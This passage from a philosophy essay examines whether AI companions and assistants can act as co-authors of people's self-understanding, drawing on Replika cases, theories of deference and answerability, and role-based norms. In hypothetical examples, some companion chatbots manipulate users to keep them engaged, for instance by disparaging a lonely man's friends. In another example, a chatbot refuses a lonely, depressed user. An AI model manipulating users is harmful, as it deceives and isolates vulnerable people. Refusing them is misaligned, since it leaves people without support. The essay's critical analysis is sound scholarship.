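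The arguments for a difference in kind begin with ELIZA, the first chatbot, which Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in the mid-1960s. It rearranged what people typed, so "My mother takes care of me" could produce a question about who else in the family took care of them. Weizenbaum had it imitate a psychiatrist because a psychiatrist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats. His secretary had watched him write the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum called such reactions delusional.

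Holohan and Müller reply that the secretary may have known what she was talking to. They think Weizenbaum was too worried about the boundary between people and machines to be curious about what his colleagues were enjoying. They borrow the term "significant otherness" from Donna Haraway, who uses it for relationships with dogs and other companion species. Haraway thinks the partners in these relationships partly become who they are through the relationship.

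Their main example is Julie, a woman in her late fifties in Tennessee who told her story on a podcast. She was lonely and depressed after an abusive relationship and several moves when she downloaded Replika and created a companion called Navi. Soon she was mowing the lawn again and telling Navi about it. When a bear tried to eat her guinea fowl, Navi made her laugh by suggesting that she catch it by jumping on it and screaming. She described him as an imaginary friend and knew that he didn't exist when her phone was off. About two years later she hardly talked to him because she no longer needed to.

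Julie was clearly not deluded, and Navi seems to have helped her tell a more hopeful story about herself. But one podcast account is not enough evidence that Navi caused her recovery, or that many users do as well. Holohan and Müller themselves mention other users' experiences of addiction, isolation and abuse, and they object to companies extracting personal data.

If relationships like Julie's count, the claim that only humans can be significant others is false, which removes one reason for thinking that a chatbot can't be a co-author. But the comparison with animals is the weakest part of the defence. Haraway criticises the philosopher Jacques Derrida for writing at length about his cat seeing him naked without wondering what the cat was doing or feeling. Cats have moods and wants, but if Navi has none, someone curious about what lay behind his replies should probably ask what Luka was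 doing.

*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that nobody can verify whether an AI system is conscious, so an ethics that demands proof of inner states excludes AI from the start and leaves people's relationships with it without rules. The first point is a good reason not to be too sure that chatbots have nothing at stake. But lawmakers can protect users without settling whether chatbots are conscious, as Illinois did when it decided who may provide therapy and New York did when it required chatbots to say that they aren't human.

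Someone can defend Julie without thinking that AI differs only in degree. Holohan and Müller think she could build this relationship with Navi because he was artificial. On their view, a chatbot could differ in kind from a friend and still be good company, as a dog can.

### An assistant without a position of its own

Navi's odd replies gave Julie something outside herself to laugh at. By contrast, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, worry about AI that responds from inside the user's point of view. They use "intercept" to mean that a system anticipates what someone is about to do or want and acts before they do.

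They describe this in three parts of life. In a person's work, a model can draft a report containing knowledge she doesn't have. In her daily affairs, an assistant with access to her email, calendar and location can tell her when to leave for a meeting she hasn't looked up. In her relationship with herself, a companion designed to keep her engaged might identify what would excite her before she does, and so help create the desire.

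A human assistant who drafts letters and plans days also has a life of his own, with friends and evening plans, and he sees his employer from that position. Schiller and colleagues argue that an AI assistant has no independent position and exists only in relation to the user's. They think this matters because people come to know themselves partly by being seen from outside, which can be uncomfortable. Users like AI companions because they don't judge, but feeling ashamed in front of someone is one way people learn how others see them.

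This would be a difference in kind in the third sense, because every human being has a point of view, even a butler who never mentions his opinions. But the premise that chatbots have none is doubtful. GPT-4o's suggestions moved Indian writers towards American ways of describing their festivals, and in StorySage it added cheerful feelings to people's memories. Neither change came from the user's point of view. Osler's worry about prejudice in the training data would also make little sense if chatbots only reflected their users.

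Schiller and her colleagues could answer that a slant is not a position, because nobody arrived at it by living a life. That seems right, but the objection is then that the chatbot lacks a life, which is close to the argument about having something at stake.

Schiller and colleagues also predict two ways in which AI could interfere with how people change. An assistant that works best with predictable users might keep catering to a user's existing preferences, making it harder for her to notice that she wants something new. They call this the "essentialist self 2.0". Or a system might learn to track her changing moods and exploit them to hold her attention. They think companies may find a mixture of the two most profitable.

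These are possibilities rather than findings, and the second has a precedent. According to the article, public relations firms have tried to shape people's desires for decades, but AI can do this for each person separately, without staff writing every message. That sounds like a large difference in degree.

### Who rules when the adviser is a company's model

Someone who acts on a plan an assistant made for her may wonder afterwards whether the decision was really hers. Garnett's article is mainly about a more extreme case, the Deferential Wife, whom the philosopher Thomas Hill described in 1973. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to another city for his job. She is proud to do so, and Garnett assumes nobody is threatening her, though he admits this is unrealistic.

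Many people feel that a woman who defers to her husband lacks autonomy, but it is hard to say why. If autonomy means being governed by one's true self, she may have it, since deference may be part of her deepest self. Even if she falsely believes that men matter more than women, she would still be governing herself, though badly.

Garnett proposes that people govern themselves when nobody else rules them. The Deferential Wife's husband rules her because she treats his wanting her to do something as a weighty reason to do it, whatever it is. A robber's victim has a similar reason. She hands over her purse, but she would have handed over her ring or stood on one leg if the robber had wanted that instead.

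Trusting an expert is different, because it means relying on her judgement, not her wishes. Suppose a doctor recommends a medicine, and her patient then sees an email on her screen revealing that she has a grudge against him and wants him to take it because it will harm him, though she thinks another medicine would be best for his condition. If he still trusts her expertise, he will take the other medicine.

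The Deferential Wife may have chosen her life freely, as a soldier can freely choose a life under orders. Garnett thinks such a choice preserves one kind of autonomy but not another. He describes a man who dreamed of being an architect but took over the family farm because he believed he should do what his father wanted. Although the son chose to defer, his father decided what he would do with his life, so Garnett calls the life ghost-written. Garnett also thinks that making other people deferential, whether on purpose or through negligence, is wrong unless something justifies it. Parents do this when they teach their daughters to obey men.

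Garnett's definition allows a company to be the one who rules. But most people who consult a chatbot are not like the Deferential Wife. The participant in Norway who asked why they always fell for unavailable partners wanted a good judgement, as a patient does, and wasn't trying to please OpenAI. Garnett says the dangers of relying on other people's judgement need a separate theory, and Byrne's narrative deference is mostly reliance of this sort.

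The doctor with a grudge is a better comparison. Suppose a company trains its AI companions to keep people talking, and one tells a lonely man that his friends have never understood him. He takes this as an opinion about his friends, but the companion says it because such remarks keep users online. He is like a patient who hasn't seen the email. The company has influenced his story by misleading him, even though he never agreed to do what it wants.

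Martin, the man in Denmark who felt that his companion Quinn was begging him to stay, is closer to the Deferential Wife. If he stayed because he thought leaving would hurt Quinn, he would be acting out of care, which Garnett distinguishes from deference. But if he would do anything Quinn asked, he would be deferring to a character that probably wants nothing. The company would then rule him only if it used some control over Quinn's requests to get what it wanted. The audit of companion apps didn't establish that any company had done this.

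In a footnote, Garnett adds that two people can't defer to each other, because if each wants only what the other wants, neither has a wish for the other to follow. A chatbot and a user who go along with each other are in a similar position, except that the user has to type first. Her passing guess can then become part of her story even though neither had much evidence for it.

Garnett's argument could establish a difference in kind only in the second sense, as a duty not to make users deferential. Even in that sense, it doesn't separate AI from people, because his examples are husbands and fathers. The premise that users submit to a company's will is the most likely to be false, but his point about negligence doesn't depend on it. A company may wrong its users by making it very easy for them to stop thinking, even if it doesn't care what they decide.

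### Answering for one's own story

Andrea Westlund, another philosopher of autonomy, is less concerned with who first thought of a story. In *Authors, narrators, and autonomous agents*, Westlund (2023) distinguishes three things an author might be: someone who makes something, someone who creates a text, or a figure the text implies, such as the person readers imagine behind a memoir. Westlund argues that when we interpret our own lives, we construct ourselves as authors and take responsibility for the result. We can't do this well alone, because each of us sees our life from one place and time, and other people's stories overlap with ours.

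Westlund uses "responsibility" to mean being ready to answer for oneself. In *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, she says she has never been strongly tempted by the idea of a "true" self. She thinks a motive belongs to someone if that person is answerable for it. Lee (2022), writing in *Hypatia*, summarises Westlund's view as requiring a disposition to answer to critical perspectives from outside.

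The man whose StorySage autobiography said that a lonely year at school had taught him resilience might keep that sentence, and his brother might read it and say, "You cried every morning until Easter." If the man can explain why he still thinks the year made him stronger, or admits that it didn't, he is taking responsibility for his story. On Westlund's view, it then matters little that a model wrote the sentence. Garnett would be less satisfied in the farmer's case, because the farmer's ability to defend his life doesn't change the fact that his father chose it.

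However, a chatbot that helps people write their stories can now also supply their answers to questions about them. The man could ask it how to reply to his brother and repeat what it said. Garnett describes people who hide their deference, even from themselves, by giving good reasons that came from the person they defer to and that don't really move them. The brother would have to keep asking until the man ran out of prepared answers.

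The chapter *Answerability* makes a deeper objection to Westlund. It argues that being answerable may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy, which also depends on a person's circumstances. A woman might defend her story fluently to anyone who asked, even though a controlling husband had let her hear only one version of it. The same would be true if her only adviser were a chatbot that someone else had set up to give her that version.

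Westlund requires the person whose story it is to be answerable, but she doesn't require this of everyone who helps. A chatbot can't take responsibility for an interpretation as a sister can. Excluding it as a co-author for that reason would make a difference in the first sense, but this needs the further premise that helpers must be answerable too, and Granny is a counterexample to that.

A chatbot could give someone practice in answering for herself by asking why she believes what she does. *Who Do We Think We Are?* (2019) argues that telling our story to an audience is as likely to unsettle our idea of who we are as to confirm it. A chatbot that nearly always confirms that idea is therefore a poor audience in one respect, but a company could change this without changing the kind of thing a chatbot is.

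### What companions offer and what they risk

Leuenberger's *Who Am I When You're a Bot?* (2026) weighs what AI companions can do for people's ideas about themselves. According to her summary, users can talk about something embarrassing, shocking or dull without burdening anyone. This can reveal inconsistencies in how they see themselves, as a diary can. They can also try being someone else. A shy woman might practise being blunt, or a man might find out how it feels to speak openly as gay before he tells anyone he knows.

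Leuenberger traces several risks to the same features. A man may speak cruelly for months to a companion that rarely objects, and not notice that he is cruel. He needn't show it any empathy, and he may carry the habit over to people. She also thinks that vulnerability and working through difficulties make relationships worthwhile, and so add meaning to an identity that partly depends on them. Someone who spends years with a companion may miss out on that meaning. Other people may also mock the relationship, which makes it harder for the user to be at ease with a part of himself that matters to him.

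These risks support special duties for companies, the second meaning of a difference in kind. Leuenberger recommends designs such as an adjustable level of agreeableness. The risks don't show that AI companions can't be co-authors, since she assumes that companions can influence how people see themselves.

Her prediction about lost empathy is the claim that most needs evidence. Someone who is rude to an AI companion may become ruder to people, or may be kinder to them because he has vented his frustration. The claim that these relationships involve no vulnerability is also too strong, since an update to Replika hurt its users. The stigma comes from other people, so it could disappear without any change in the technology.

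An adjustable setting also has a drawback, because a man who doesn't notice that he is cruel has no reason to choose a companion that would tell him.

### Different rules for different roles

One set of duties may not suit every chatbot. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Leuenberger, propose that the rules should depend partly on the role an AI plays. Human relationships differ in how far they involve care, exchange, authority and sex, and people judge behaviour accordingly. For example, a boss may give orders to an employee, but an employee may not give orders to a boss.

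In their example, someone tells a chatbot that they are lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss their personal life and suggests looking elsewhere for help. This might be a sensible limit for a maths tutor, but it would be a serious failure in an app that screens people for mental health problems.

On this approach, we would compare an AI acting as a therapist with human therapists, and an AI friend with human friends. Earp and colleagues don't apply the human rules to AI unchanged, because AI doesn't tire and probably has no conscious experience, both of which may affect how well it can fill a role. They also call relationships with AI "layered", since a company stands behind the chatbot and shapes what it does. Clinics also stand behind therapists and shape what they do, so layered relationships aren't unique to AI.

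The proposal depends on being able to tell which role a chatbot is playing. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) suggests that this is often difficult. The study surveyed 204 heavy users of Replika or ChatGPT and interviewed 30. Replika is marketed mainly for companionship and ChatGPT for practical tasks, but users of both moved easily between companionship and practical help. The participants in Norway did the same, asking about both potatoes and their childhoods. The paper compares this to human relationships, which also vary. A friend may help with someone's tax return and then listen to her talk about her divorce.

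An accountant who is also a client's friend owes her confidentiality about the accounts even over dinner. Professions can also restrict which roles their members combine, as therapists' codes do, because people can go to someone else for the other role. A general-purpose chatbot may be tutor, friend and adviser within ten minutes, and many people use it because they don't have to go anywhere else.

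Companies could instead base a chatbot's duties on what the user is talking about. If a student stops asking about algebra and says that he has nobody to talk to, the chatbot could take on some of a counsellor's duties from that point, even if the company sells it as a maths tutor. It could respond to what he said and help him find a person to talk to. This is difficult because people often change the subject gradually. A student who says that he is stupid at algebra, as his father always told him, is still asking for help with algebra, but he has also begun to talk about who he is.
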